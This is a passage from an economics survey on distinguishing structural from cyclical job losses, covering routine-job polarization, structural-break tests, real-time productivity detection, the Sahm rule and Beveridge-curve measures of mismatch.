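The 79 percent is the share of all employees who worked in industries of the structural type, including growing ones, so it doesn't mean that four-fifths of the lost jobs were structural. An industry that barely changed counted as much as one of the same size that collapsed. Because Groshen and Potter measured each industry's growth against the average, about half of employment would fall in the structural groups by chance if growth in the recession were unrelated to growth in the recovery. The 51 percent for the earlier recessions is about that share.

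The result also depends on when demand for workers recovers. In the earlier example, one industry shrinks by 6 percent in a slump while the rest of the economy shrinks by 1 percent. If employers are still cutting jobs a year after the recession officially ends, as they were in the first year of the recovery that began in late 2001, that industry may lose another 2 percent and the rest another 0.5 percent. The method would then class the industry as a structural loser, because it did worse than average in both periods, and the rest of the economy as a structural gainer, because it did better. All employment would count as structural, even if every job returned the following year.

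Groshen and Potter's second piece of evidence was that temporary layoffs, in which employers expect to recall the worker, had added substantially to unemployment in the four recessions before 1990 but barely at all in 2001. They said this was consistent with structural change but did not prove it, and they listed other possible reasons for the decline. Fewer workers had union contracts, which often required temporary layoffs, and unemployment insurance had begun to charge employers more for repeated layoffs. Firms had also come to rely on temporary-help agencies, and the personnel supply industry accounted for 39 percent of the payroll jobs lost in the 2001 recession. A factory that once furloughed its own staff in a slump could now send agency workers home, which would not be recorded as a temporary layoff even if the cause was just as cyclical.

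Vacancy data suggested weak demand. The new Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey showed that hiring, layoffs and vacancies were all slightly lower in 2002 than in 2001. By Abraham and Katz's reasoning, vacancies should have risen if workers were merely slow to move to the growing industries. Groshen and Potter thought that uncertainty and weak financial markets were discouraging employers from creating jobs, but those conditions also commonly weaken demand.

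The first rebuttal came less than four months later, in December 2003, when Ellen Rissman of the Chicago Fed concluded in *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* that shifts across broad industries did not adequately explain the slow job growth. Daniel Aaronson, Rissman and Daniel Sullivan made the case at greater length in 2004. They examined several measures of reallocation and found little evidence that it had been unusual enough to explain the weak recovery.

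Groshen and Potter wrote in a note that later data might show the losses to be slow cyclical adjustment after all. Total payrolls began to grow almost as soon as their article appeared, but this did not show whether the losses were cyclical, since they too expected hiring to resume eventually. Results for individual industries are more informative, and they were mixed. Manufacturing never regained the about 3 million jobs it had lost since 2000, which supports their structural interpretation, although import competition was an important cause alongside technology. Securities firms, which they had classed as structural losers, recovered their lost jobs by 2007. Nondepository lenders, a group that includes mortgage brokers, had looked like structural gainers but shrank sharply when the housing boom ended. Twelve months of recovery had been too short to show which declines would last and which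 gains depended on a credit boom.

### Routine jobs and recessions

Jaimovich and Siu, who first circulated their paper in February 2012, sorted workers by occupation instead of industry. They wanted to connect jobless recoveries with job polarization, the growth of high-wage and low-wage work at the expense of middle-wage jobs. Earlier research had traced polarization to machines and software that do routine tasks, which a person can do by following well-defined instructions. Bank tellers, secretaries and machine operators do mostly routine work, while managers, programmers, janitors and home health aides do not. Routine occupations held 58 percent of US jobs in 1981 and 44 percent in 2011.

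Jaimovich and Siu found that routine employment declined in steps, not gradually as most economists had described. Relative to the population, it fell by about 5 percent in the recession of 1990–91 and the two years after it, then held roughly steady until 2001. It fell by another 6 percent around the 2001 recession, leveled off again, and then fell by 12 percent around the recession that ended in 2009. They calculated that 92 percent of the total decline took place during recessions or within six months on either side, periods that cover only about a quarter of the years studied. In later versions of the paper, the figure is 88 percent.

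They also argued that polarization accounts for the jobless recoveries. Routine occupations made up 87 to 93 percent of the job losses in each of the three recessions since 1990, and only routine employment failed to recover afterwards. To test this, they replaced the path of routine employment after each recent recession with its average path after the three earlier ones. They concluded that the recoveries would then not have been jobless.

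This last exercise is accounting, so it does not identify a cause. If nearly all the missing jobs are in one group, a fast recovery in that group will produce a fast recovery overall, whatever had been holding the group back.

The 92 percent figure also does not show that displacement speeds up in recessions, because steady displacement can produce a similar figure. Suppose technology removes routine jobs at a constant 1 percent a year. Once a decade, a two-year slump temporarily removes another 7 percent, which returns over the next eight years. Routine employment falls by 9 percent in the slump. Over the following eight years, it loses 8 percent to technology and regains 7 percent from the recovery, for a net fall of 1 percent. The recession therefore accounts for 90 percent of the decade's decline, even though the pace of technological change was constant. The steady losses also offset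 the recovery in routine jobs, so it barely appears in the data. Jaimovich and Siu could be right that polarization made recoveries jobless even if it did not happen mainly in recessions. Their own theoretical model treats technological change as a trend.

Foote and Ryan published their doubts later in 2012 in *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*. They found that recessions hit workers of all skill levels at about the same time and that even highly skilled workers suffered, especially in the last two downturns. They found no evidence that polarization caused the recent drop in the job-finding rate. If recessions were when unemployed workers from middle-skill jobs moved into other kinds of work, more of them should have taken high-skill or low-skill jobs, or left the labor force, than in good years. Foote and Ryan found that they were no more likely to do so.

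In a version published in 2015, Foote and Ryan added that middle-skill occupations had always been more cyclical than others, partly because many of these workers are in volatile industries. This is Abraham and Katz's objection applied to occupations. A builder or machine operator can lose a job in a recession because construction and manufacturing are shrinking, even if no new machine has replaced them. But Foote and Ryan did not dismiss polarization. They found that unemployed middle-skill workers had few good alternatives outside their own kind of work, and they linked the loss of middle-skill jobs to the long decline in men's labor force participation.

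Paul Gaggl and Sylvia Kaufmann's findings in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* were closer to those of Jaimovich and Siu. They grouped occupations by how their employment moved over the business cycle from 1976 to 2013, without first deciding which ones were routine. The occupations fell into two clusters that roughly matched the routine and non-routine categories, and both clusters had a structural break around 1990. They estimated that without the breaks, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after each of the three recessions. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from how researchers classify jobs, but it doesn't establish what caused the break, because employers can send routine work abroad as well as automate it.

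If technology caused jobless recoveries in the United States, other developed countries should have had them too. Their employers had access to the same computers and industrial robots, and middle-skill jobs were disappearing in Europe as well. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), using 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, output recovered more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, but employment did not. Job recoveries were also no slower than before in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots, or among middle-skill workers.

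These results are strong evidence against a general rule that automation makes recoveries jobless. Technology may still have had this effect only in the United States, where employers can dismiss workers more easily than in much of Europe. During a recession, a firm in Ohio might lay off workers whose jobs a German firm would cut over ten years as people retired. But this explanation of the jobless recoveries depends on American institutions as well as technology.

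Jaimovich and Siu's finding that US routine employment fell in steps, and that the lost jobs did not return, has held up better than their explanation for it. Other researchers challenged the explanation within a year, but cross-country evidence against a general version of it took another five years to appear.

### When a recession brings displacement forward

A slump can trigger automation that an employer had been putting off, as with the invoice clerks described earlier. Groshen and Potter suggested that some firms had come to use recessions to close old plants and change how work is done.

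Cases like these make it hard to divide job losses into cyclical and structural parts, because two reasonable definitions give different answers. Suppose a bank would have replaced its clerks with software in 2005, but a recession led it to do so in 2001. The jobs did not return when demand recovered, so by the usual test the loss was structural. But if the government had prevented the recession, the clerks would have worked for four more years, so in that sense the loss was cyclical. The structural description is more useful for deciding whether to help the clerks change occupation, and the cyclical one for deciding how hard to fight the next recession.

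Adding up technological and cyclical job losses raises the same problem that Weintraub's staff faced with output per worker in the 1930s. None of the clerks would have lost their jobs in 2001 without the recession, but all of them would have been rehired if not for the software. Each cause accounts for the whole loss, so a statistical method can divide the loss between them only by assuming how to split the overlap.

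Observers can learn only so much from uneven job losses while a recession is still under way. Jaimovich and Siu found that routine occupations accounted for 97 percent of the job losses in the recessions of 1970 and 1975, and for more than all of the net loss in 1982, when other employment grew. Routine jobs came back after those recessions but not after the recessions from 1990 on, when their share of the losses was slightly smaller. An observer who saw in 1991 that secretaries and machine operators were bearing most of the losses would have seen the same pattern as in earlier recessions. The difference appeared only in the recovery, and it took time to recognize because employment after earlier recessions had sometimes needed more than two years to regain half its loss.

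## Statistical tests for structural breaks and how long they take

Formal tests for a structural break can show that a series has changed and roughly when. But they need data from after the change, often several years of it, and they do not identify the cause.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

Gregory Chow published the simplest test in 1960, for cases in which the economist already has a date in mind. *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, a Bank of England paper, gives the example of Britain's move to inflation targeting in 1992. The economist fits one model to the whole sample, then separate models to the data before and after the date, and compares how well they fit:

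*F* = [(SSR − SSR₁ − SSR₂) / *k*] / [(SSR₁ + SSR₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)]

SSR is the sum of squared residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted model) for the whole sample, and SSR₁ and SSR₂ are the same sums for the two parts. There are *n* observations, and the model has *k* coefficients. Splitting the sample always improves the fit, and *F* is large when the improvement is more than chance would usually produce.

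Suppose employment in an occupation grew by an average of 0.2 percent a month for 40 months and then shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a month for 20. Monthly growth varied around each average with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The model has one parameter, the average, so *k* is 1, and *F* comes to 4.8. Without a break, *F* would exceed 4.0 only 5 percent of the time, so the change is statistically significant.

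In *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, Boldea and Hall (2025) warn that a significant result at a chosen date may reflect a change at a different date. Anyone who splits employment data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 faces this problem, because the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates eight months earlier. A Chow test could easily give a significant result for both months.

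### Searching for an unknown date

Richard Quandt suggested, also in 1960, that economists calculate *F* for every possible date and use the largest value. The largest of many *F* statistics will often be high by chance, so the usual threshold is too low, and for about 30 years nobody knew the right one. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, supplied the theory for the statistic

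sup *F* = the largest *F*(*b*) for all dates *b* between 0.15*n* and 0.85*n*

With one coefficient, searching for the break date raises the 5 percent threshold from about 4 to about 8.7. The 4.8 in the example is therefore significant only if the economist chose the date beforehand.

Even the higher thresholds can be too low in small samples. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a forecasting model of US GDP on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The standard theory gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning a statistic this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time without a break. When he simulated the distribution from the data, the p-value rose to 0.106 and the break was no longer significant. One method of dating the break gave a 90 percent interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011.

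The search leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the sample because a break there would have too few observations on one side of it. If a break happened three months ago, the economist has only three observations to estimate the new average, and one odd month can produce a very large *F*. In a monthly series from January 2015 to November 2026, the rule excludes almost two years at the end, so economists could not use the test to look for a break after early 2025.

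Trimming less from the ends of the sample produces more false alarms. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated 55 years of monthly data with no break and trimmed only 5 percent from each end. The test raised a false alarm 8.6 percent of the time, when it should have done so 5 percent of the time. Shortening the sample so that 15 percent covers fewer months does not help, because the test still needs enough observations after the break.

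In 2003, Andrews proposed a separate test for breaks at the end of the sample. It compares the model's errors over, say, the latest 12 months with those in every earlier 12-month stretch. If fewer than 5 percent of the earlier stretches had errors as large, the latest year counts as a break. However, a temporary shock or a rise in volatility can also produce unusually large errors.

Van Norden ran this test on Canadian output per worker, using the figures as Statistics Canada published them each quarter from 1990 to 2009. Most of the apparent breaks turned up during recessions, which is a serious weakness for anyone trying to distinguish displacement from a slump. They also tended to disappear abruptly as new data arrived. Evidence of a change in early 1999, for example, lasted only until a revision of GDP in May 2002.

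He also simulated how long the test would take to detect a genuine change. If productivity growth doubled from 1.4 to 2.8 percent a year, the test had at least an even chance of detecting the change after about six quarters. If growth rose by half, to 2.1 percent, it took about five years to reach the same chance.

### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks in 1998. The economist first tests for any break at all. If there is one, he or she looks for the date at which a further break would improve the fit most, and continues until the improvement is no longer significant. With ℓ breaks already in the model, the statistic is

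sup *F*(ℓ + 1 | ℓ) = [SSR(ℓ) − SSR(ℓ + 1)] / σ²

where SSR(ℓ) is the sum of squared residuals with ℓ breaks, SSR(ℓ + 1) is the lowest sum possible after adding one more, and σ² is the variance of the residuals. Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. Boldea and Hall therefore suggest a 1 percent threshold for each test when looking for up to five breaks, which keeps the total risk to about 5 percent.

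In principle, this method could separate temporary job losses from lasting ones. If employment falls in a recession and later returns to its old level, the series has two breaks that cancel out, whereas it has only one if the jobs never return. Until the recovery comes, however, both series have a single break, so the test cannot distinguish them.

### Adding up forecast errors

The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, uses a different idea. Brown, Durbin and Evans introduced it in 1975. The economist forecasts each observation from the ones before it and adds up the errors. If nothing has changed, positive and negative errors roughly cancel, but after a break they tend to have the same sign and the sum drifts. When the forecast is simply the average of all earlier observations, the standardized error in month *t* is

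*wₜ* = (*yₜ* − average of *y*₁ to *yₜ*₋₁) / √(1 + 1/(*t* − 1))

and the running total is

*Sₜ* = (*w*₂ + … + *wₜ*) / (σ√*n*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The 5 percent test finds a break if *Sₜ*, ignoring its sign, ever exceeds 0.947 × (1 + 2*t*/*n*).

The test is slow because the total includes every error from before the break. Suppose each error has a standard deviation of 1, and a break after 100 months shifts each later error by 0.5. Twenty months later, the shift has added 10 to the total. The total of all 120 errors has a standard deviation of √120, or about 11, so the shift is hard to see. The total of the last 20 errors alone has a standard deviation of only √20, or about 4.5, so the same shift would be easier to see there.

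Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, add up the errors from the newest to the oldest. They found that this detects breaks in the middle or at the end of a sample much more often than the original CUSUM test. A version for continuous monitoring also detects breaks much sooner.

### Testing again every month

All the tests above except the monitoring version of CUSUM assume that the economist runs them once. Someone watching the labor market would rerun them whenever new data came out, and each run could produce a false alarm. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how this risk grows in clinical trials in 1969. If researchers repeat a 5 percent test as data accumulate and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent after five looks, 19 percent after ten and 25 percent after twenty.

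Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) pointed out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that repeating such a test indefinitely raises the probability of finding a nonexistent break to one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a sum of random errors wanders. The typical size of the sum after *n* months grows in proportion to √*n*, but its largest excursions grow slightly faster, so they eventually cross any boundary that is a fixed multiple of √*n*.

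Their solution was a boundary that widens fast enough to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent however long the monitoring lasts. Otto and Breitung give the formula for a CUSUM version. With *T* months of stable history and monitoring now in month *t*, the alarm goes off when

|sum of errors since month *T*| / (σ√*T*) > √{ *r* [ln *r* − ln α²] }, where *r* = *t*/*T*

and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, here 0.05. With ten years of history, the total has to reach 28 standard deviations of a monthly error after one year of monitoring and 40 after ten years. The table converts this into the average monthly error needed for an alarm and compares it with the error needed in a test that someone runs only once.

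| Months since monitoring began | Average error needed in a single test (standard deviations) | Average error needed with the widening boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.57 | 2.36 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 120 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

In the first year of monitoring, the protection against false alarms lets the test detect only the most extreme changes. Chu and colleagues found that the delay also depends on the size of the change, the amount of noise and when the break occurs. A break long after monitoring began takes longer to detect because the total already contains years of errors from before the break.

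*Fast Online Changepoint Detection* (2024) describes another family of boundaries, with an adjustable parameter that shortens the delay by lowering the boundary. Factories use control charts to watch for faulty production. According to *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020), engineers usually set these charts by the average time between alarms, so a false alarm is certain to come eventually. That may suit a factory where checking a machine is cheap, but it is less suitable for setting interest rates. An economist who follows hundreds of occupations at once will have even more false alarms.

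### An illustration of detection delay

This example uses invented numbers. A survey measures employment in an occupation with a standard error of 4 percent at each date. Starting in a certain month, the occupation loses 0.5 percent of its jobs each month relative to a comparison group whose employment is known exactly.

The change between two dates includes the sampling errors of both, so its standard error is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 percent. If the economist waits for a change of two standard errors, the loss has to reach 11.3 percent of the jobs, which takes about 23 months at 0.5 percent a month.

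| Version of the example | Months until the signal |
|---|---|
| As described | 23 |
| The occupation loses 1 percent a month | 12 |
| The survey is four times as large, so the standard error is 2 percent | 12 |
| The economist wants an 80 percent chance of a signal | 33 |
| The threshold is three standard errors | 34 |
| The economist fits a trend line to every month's figure | 15 |

After 23 months, the chance of a signal is only even, because sampling error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. An economist who does not know when the decline began needs a threshold closer to three standard errors, for the reason Andrews gave. Using every month's data instead of two dates helps a great deal, but the table's 15-month figure is correct only if the starting date is known and each month's error is independent. Surveys often interview the same households for several months,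 so their errors are correlated and the gain is smaller.

These delays apply only if the displacement shows up in the comparison and nothing else affects the two groups differently. They also don't account for later revisions to the job counts.

### The productivity speed-up of the 1990s

Economists have tried before to detect a technological break as it happened. US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3 percent a year over the following decade, as businesses invested heavily in information technology. Until around 2000, most economists did not believe the change would last. Van Norden quotes Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen's later judgment that even in 1998, economists using normal statistical tests would have attributed the faster growth to the business cycle. Forecasters barely raised their long-run estimates before 1999.

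In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) tested for a break at an unknown date in durable-goods manufacturing productivity, using monthly data from 1947 to the spring of 2001. Van Norden reports that he found a break with a p-value of 0.0016. The break came around 1994 in some of his series and in 1997 in others, so he could confirm it only four to seven years later.

Even then, Hansen could do so only by trimming 5 percent of the sample from each end. With the usual 15 percent, he could not have tested any date after early 1993. Van Norden's simulations correct the p-value to about 0.01, which is still strong evidence. In *US Labor Productivity*, part of the documentation for the free statistical package strucchange, the routine for dating breaks sets aside 15 percent by default. It puts the best single break in December 1981, though a standard criterion for choosing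 the number of breaks slightly favors none.

The documentation also includes an exercise that treats 1964 to 1979 as the stable period and starts monitoring in January 1980. Changing only the boundary moves the alarm by 21 months, from August 1998 to May 2000. Neither date measures the delay in detecting the 1990s speed-up, because the comparison is with the 1960s and 1970s.

James Kahn and Robert Rich of the New York Fed tried to shorten the delay by adding other data. In the long run, pay per hour and consumption per hour worked should grow at the same rate as productivity, so a change in the trend should appear in all three. Their model, which they published in 2007, splits each series *i* into three parts:

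*Qᵢₜ* = γᵢ*Xₜ* + λᵢ*xₜ* + *zᵢₜ*

*Xₜ* is the shared trend, *xₜ* is the shared business cycle, and *zᵢₜ* is the part specific to series *i*. The coefficients γᵢ and λᵢ measure how strongly the series follows the trend and the cycle. Trend growth can switch between a high rate, estimated at 2.9 percent a year, and a low rate, estimated at 1.3 percent. The model gives the probability of being in each state.

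Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), ran the model on the data as they stood each August. With hindsight, it dated the switch to high growth to 1997. The probability of high growth rose distinctly with the 1998 data and was close to its final value with the 1999 data, so the model would have given a first sign within a year and a conclusive one within two. An earlier version, *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003), found that nobody could have inferred the switch from productivity figures alone, even with a variable for the business cycle added.

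This is the best result in the literature on the 1990s, but the economists designed the model after they knew about the speed-up. They also allowed only two growth rates, so any acceleration had to be a return to the pace of the 1960s. The model did much worse on new data. In the second half of 2005 it began to signal a slowdown. The signal disappeared after the government revised pay growth upward, and Kahn and Rich described it as a brief false alarm. In September 2006 the model's estimate of the chance that growth had been in the low state early that year was well under 10 percent. Van Norden found that the estimate for the same period had risen above 95 percent by December 2008 and fallen below 60 percent 15 months later. Economists now generally date a productivity slowdown to about 2004, so the 2005 signal was probably right.

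Other tests could not confirm the original speed-up even after a decade. *Recent Trends and Structural Breaks in US and EU15 Labour Productivity Growth*, an OECD study with data to 2007, found a significant US break in the late 1990s only if it assumed very strong growth in the following two years. It did find a significant mid-1990s break in the gap between US and European productivity growth. A comparison can make a break easier to find, but part of this one came from Europe, which had stopped catching up.

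### Separating trend from cycle at the end of the data

Instead of testing for a break, economists can split a series into a smooth trend and a temporary cycle:

*yₜ* = τₜ + *cₜ*

Losses in the trend τₜ are then structural and losses in the cycle *cₜ* are cyclical. The Hodrick-Prescott filter, a common method, chooses the trend that minimizes

Σ(*yₜ* − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first term keeps the trend close to the data, and the second penalizes changes in its slope. The economist sets λ, and a higher value gives a smoother trend.

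The filter estimates the trend at each date using data from before and after it, but at the end of the series there are no later data to use. Suppose employment in an occupation has been steady at 100,000 and has just dropped to 94,000. If it is back at 100,000 two years later, the filter will treat most of the drop as cyclical. If it is still at 94,000, the filter will lower its estimate of the trend. Today's estimate has to be the same in both cases because the data available today are the same.

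Separating trend from cycle can also be circular, as Kahn and Rich illustrate with Robert Gordon's skepticism about the 1990s productivity speed-up. Gordon attributed about half of the speed-up to a booming economy, but he judged the size of the boom by comparing output with an assumed trend. If he had assumed faster trend growth, the boom would have looked smaller and more of the speed-up would have looked permanent.

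*The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), by Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden, compares estimates of the output gap made from the data available at each date with estimates made in hindsight. The output gap is the percentage difference between actual output and its trend, and central banks use it to judge how weak demand is. Across several estimation methods, the revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. Corrections to the published data caused only a small part of the revisions. Most of the revision occurred because later observations changed the estimated trend, so more accurate statistics would not have solved the problem.

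Estimates of the natural rate of unemployment are also very uncertain. In *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?* (1997), Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson calculated a typical 95 percent interval for 1990 of 5.1 to 7.7 percent. Actual unemployment averaged 5.6 percent that year, so the data were consistent with either an overheated labor market or a slightly weak one. The interval is almost three times as wide as the rise from 4.8 to 5.7 percent that the central bank had to interpret in the earlier example.

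### Recession signals

Recessions are easier to recognize quickly than lasting breaks because many series fall sharply at once. One way to detect them is with a Markov-switching model, which James Hamilton applied to US output in 1989. His model assumes that the economy moves between expansion and recession with fixed probabilities of switching. Each new figure raises or lowers the estimated probability of a recession. Kahn and Rich's model builds on Hamilton's and also assumes two states with fixed switching probabilities.

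Suppose output grows by an average of 0.8 percent a quarter in expansions and falls by an average of 0.4 percent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points in both. A recession begins in 5 percent of expansion quarters and has a 75 percent chance of continuing each quarter. If output falls by 0.4 percent after a long expansion, the probability that a recession has begun is only 14 percent, because recessions are rare, even though a fall of that size is about three times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. The probability of being in a recession rises to 35 percent after a second such quarter and 56 percent after a third.

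The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler rule in 2019, as a trigger for automatic payments to households. Let *Ūₜ* be the average unemployment rate over the latest three months. The rule signals a recession when

*Ūₜ* − min(*Ūₜ*₋₁, …, *Ūₜ*₋₁₂) ≥ 0.5 percentage points

In past US data, the Sahm rule usually signals a recession within a few months of its start. In July 2024 the unemployment rate reached 4.3 percent, raising its three-month average to 4.13 percent. That was 0.53 points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months, 3.6 percent, and exceeded the rule's 0.5-point threshold. The rule therefore signaled a recession, but none followed. Sahm said at the time that the economy was probably not in recession and that growth in the number of people looking for work had contributed to the rise in unemployment.

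Even a correct signal does not identify the cause. If the job-finding rate fell from 30 to 25 percent, as in the earlier example, the Sahm rule would give a signal in the fourth month, whether employers had stopped hiring because sales were poor or because software was doing the work. The rule could also miss displacement that came gradually. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, the difference in the formula would never exceed 0.48. The rule would give no signal in five years, although unemployment would have risen by 2.4 points.

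## Vacancies and unemployment: the calls of 2010 and 2022

Formal tests for a break take years, so economists who have to judge sooner often turn to the Beveridge curve. Abraham and Katz did so in 1986, using newspaper advertisements to measure vacancies. BLS has measured vacancies directly since December 2000. Since then, economists have used the curve to make two prominent judgments that turned out to be wrong, for different reasons. In 2010 Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, concluded that much of US unemployment was structural. In 2022 the economists Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers concluded that the Fed could not cool an overheated labor market without a large rise in unemployment.

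| | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the data showed | Vacancies had risen about 20 percent in a year, but unemployment was still 9.5 percent | The vacancy rate was above 7 percent, a record, and unemployment was below 4 percent |
| Conclusion | Mismatch between workers and jobs had added about 3 points to unemployment | Vacancies could not fall far without much higher unemployment |
| What happened | Unemployment fell below 4 percent in 2018, without high inflation | By mid-2024 the vacancy rate had fallen by a third and unemployment had risen by half a point |

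### Kocherlakota's arithmetic

In the Minneapolis Fed's *Inside the FOMC*, a speech given on August 17, 2010, Kocherlakota said that the job openings rate (vacancies divided by vacancies plus employment) had risen by about 20 percent between July 2009 and June 2010. More openings should have helped unemployed people find work, yet unemployment had gone up slightly. He attributed this to "mismatch", meaning that firms had jobs but the people looking for work lived in the wrong places or had the wrong skills. Low interest rates could make factories want to hire, he said, but the Fed could not turn construction workers into manufacturing workers.

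To estimate the size of the problem, Kocherlakota used a model by the economist Robert Shimer that distributes workers and jobs at random across many small labor markets. Markets with more workers than jobs have unemployment, and those with more jobs than workers have vacancies. With an average of 210.5 workers and 205.5 jobs per market, the model reproduces the average US unemployment rate of 5.2 percent and vacancy rate of 2.9 percent for 2001 to 2007. Kocherlakota then lowered the number of jobs to 201.8 per market, where the model's vacancy rate matched the 2.2 percent of June 2010. Unemployment in the model rose to 6.3 percent, but the actual rate was 9.5 percent. He attributed the gap of about 3 points to mismatch and concluded that most existing unemployment was "not readily amenable to monetary policy".

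Three points are less than a third of 9.5 percent, so "most" is correct only for the part of unemployment above its earlier average. A more serious problem is that the 3 points were a residual. Kocherlakota calculated the unemployment rate expected if the old Beveridge curve still held, and attributed the excess to mismatch. He had no direct evidence about which workers and vacancies were failing to match, and anything else that shifts the curve would have produced the same gap.

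He also correctly predicted that unemployment would stay above 8 percent into 2012. But the prediction did not test his diagnosis, because the typical member of the Fed's policy committee also expected a rate of about 8 percent in two years, without sharing his view that mismatch was the main reason.

### Comparing industries

If workers were mismatched, some industries should have had many vacancies per unemployed worker while others had very few. Lazear and Spletzer (2012), in *The United States Labor Market*, looked for this pattern across 12 industries. They calculated the share of unemployed people who would have to change industries to equalize the ratio of unemployed workers to vacancies across them. That share rose from 14.4 percent in January 2007 to 32 percent in April 2009. By late 2011 it had returned to its pre-recession level, although almost twice as many people were still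 unemployed as in 2007.

Jobs had become scarce in every industry. In education and health care, vacancies slightly outnumbered unemployed workers in 2006, but by 2011 there were about two unemployed workers for each vacancy. Retraining builders as nurses would not have given them jobs immediately. Construction workers were 8.4 percent of the workforce but accounted for 19.4 percent of the rise in unemployment up to October 2009 and 21.5 percent of the fall over the next two and a half years.

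Despite this symmetry, the construction jobs had not come back by March 2012. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the industry of their last job, a practice that had already troubled Solow in the 1960s. Between October 2009 and March 2012, the number of unemployed construction workers fell by 787,000, but construction employment also fell, by 480,000. Many of these workers must have found jobs in other industries or stopped looking. Their job losses were structural in the sense that the jobs had not returned. But Lazear and Spletzer could rule out the possibility that large numbers of displaced workers were stuck in shrinking industries while employers in growing ones could not fill their vacancies.

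### The matching function and the mismatch index

Their measure counts workers in the wrong industry, but not how much unemployment this causes. For that, economists need a matching function, which relates the number of hires *h* to the number of vacancies *v* and unemployed people *u*:

*h* = μ *vᵃ* *u*¹⁻ᵃ

The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much vacancies matter for hiring relative to jobseekers. Matching efficiency, μ, captures everything else that affects how easily workers and employers find each other. Dividing both sides by *u* gives the job-finding rate:

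*f* = μ (*v*/*u*)*ᵃ*

If *a* is 0.5, market tightness has to quadruple for the job-finding rate to double. A fall in μ shifts the Beveridge curve outward, because people find jobs more slowly at any given level of tightness.

Şahin, Song and colleagues (2010), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, applied this function to each sector of the economy separately. They asked how many more hires there would be if someone could distribute the unemployed across sectors in the best possible way. When sectors are otherwise alike, the best distribution gives all of them the same tightness. The share of hires lost under the actual distribution is the mismatch index:

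*M* = 1 − Σ (*vᵢ*/*v*)*ᵃ* (*uᵢ*/*u*)¹⁻ᵃ

Here *vᵢ*/*v* is sector *i*'s share of all vacancies and *uᵢ*/*u* is its share of all unemployed people. Suppose there are two sectors, each with half the vacancies, but 80 percent of the unemployed are looking for work in the first. With *a* = 0.5,

*M* = 1 − (√(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2)) = 1 − (0.632 + 0.316) ≈ 0.05

so the economy loses about 5 percent of its hires. By Lazear and Spletzer's measure, 30 percent of the unemployed are in the wrong sector. The loss of hires is much smaller because jobseekers in the crowded sector still fill vacancies there, only more slowly.

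In the earlier example, recovering the lost hires would raise the job-finding rate from 30 to 31.6 percent, which would lower unemployment from 4.8 to 4.5 percent according to the steady-state formula. Unemployment would then fall further, to about 4.3 percent, because fewer people would be competing for the same vacancies.

Şahin and colleagues first circulated their paper in November 2010, three months after Kocherlakota's speech. The estimates below are from the December 2013 revision, which they published in 2014. These estimates cover the rise in unemployment from an average of 4.6 percent in 2006 to 10 percent in October 2009.

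| Sectors compared | Part of the 5.4-point rise due to mismatch (points) | Share of the rise (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 industries | 0.75 | 14 |
| 21 broad occupations | 1.15 | 21 |
| Detailed occupations | 1.58 | 29 |
| Counties and metropolitan areas | 0.14 | 3 |

When the economists allowed for differences in productivity and matching efficiency between sectors, the figure for detailed occupations fell to 0.94 points. They concluded that mismatch explained at most a third of the rise. The near-zero figure for counties is evidence against "house lock", the idea that people could not move to where the jobs were because they owed more on their homes than the homes were worth.

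Mismatch also faded. In mid-2006 the economy was losing 2 to 3 percent of its monthly hires to mismatch between industries. The loss reached 7 to 8 percent in mid-2009 and then dropped almost to its old level. It also rose and fell around the 2001 recession, but by less. The index therefore follows the business cycle, much as Lilien's measure of dispersion did.

The estimates are an upper limit in one respect, because the ideal distribution assumes that workers can change sector freely. But they leave out mismatch within a sector. Şahin and colleagues gave the example of web developers in Santa Clara County whose skills are obsolete. If the county has many unemployed web developers and many vacancies for web developers, the index shows little mismatch, even if none of the unemployed can do the advertised jobs. New software often changes the work within an occupation, so this is a serious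 gap in the evidence on technological displacement.

The index also depends only on shares. If a technology reduced vacancies by the same proportion in every occupation, the index would not change, and the job losses would look like weak demand. The index is better at detecting technologies that affect some kinds of work more than others. Şahin and colleagues sorted occupations into four groups, by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual or cognitive. They found that mismatch between the groups accounted for 0.67 percentage points of the rise in unemployment, only about an eighth of the total. Routine manual work lost vacancies and gained jobseekers fastest, which fits Jaimovich and Siu's finding that most of the jobs lost were routine.

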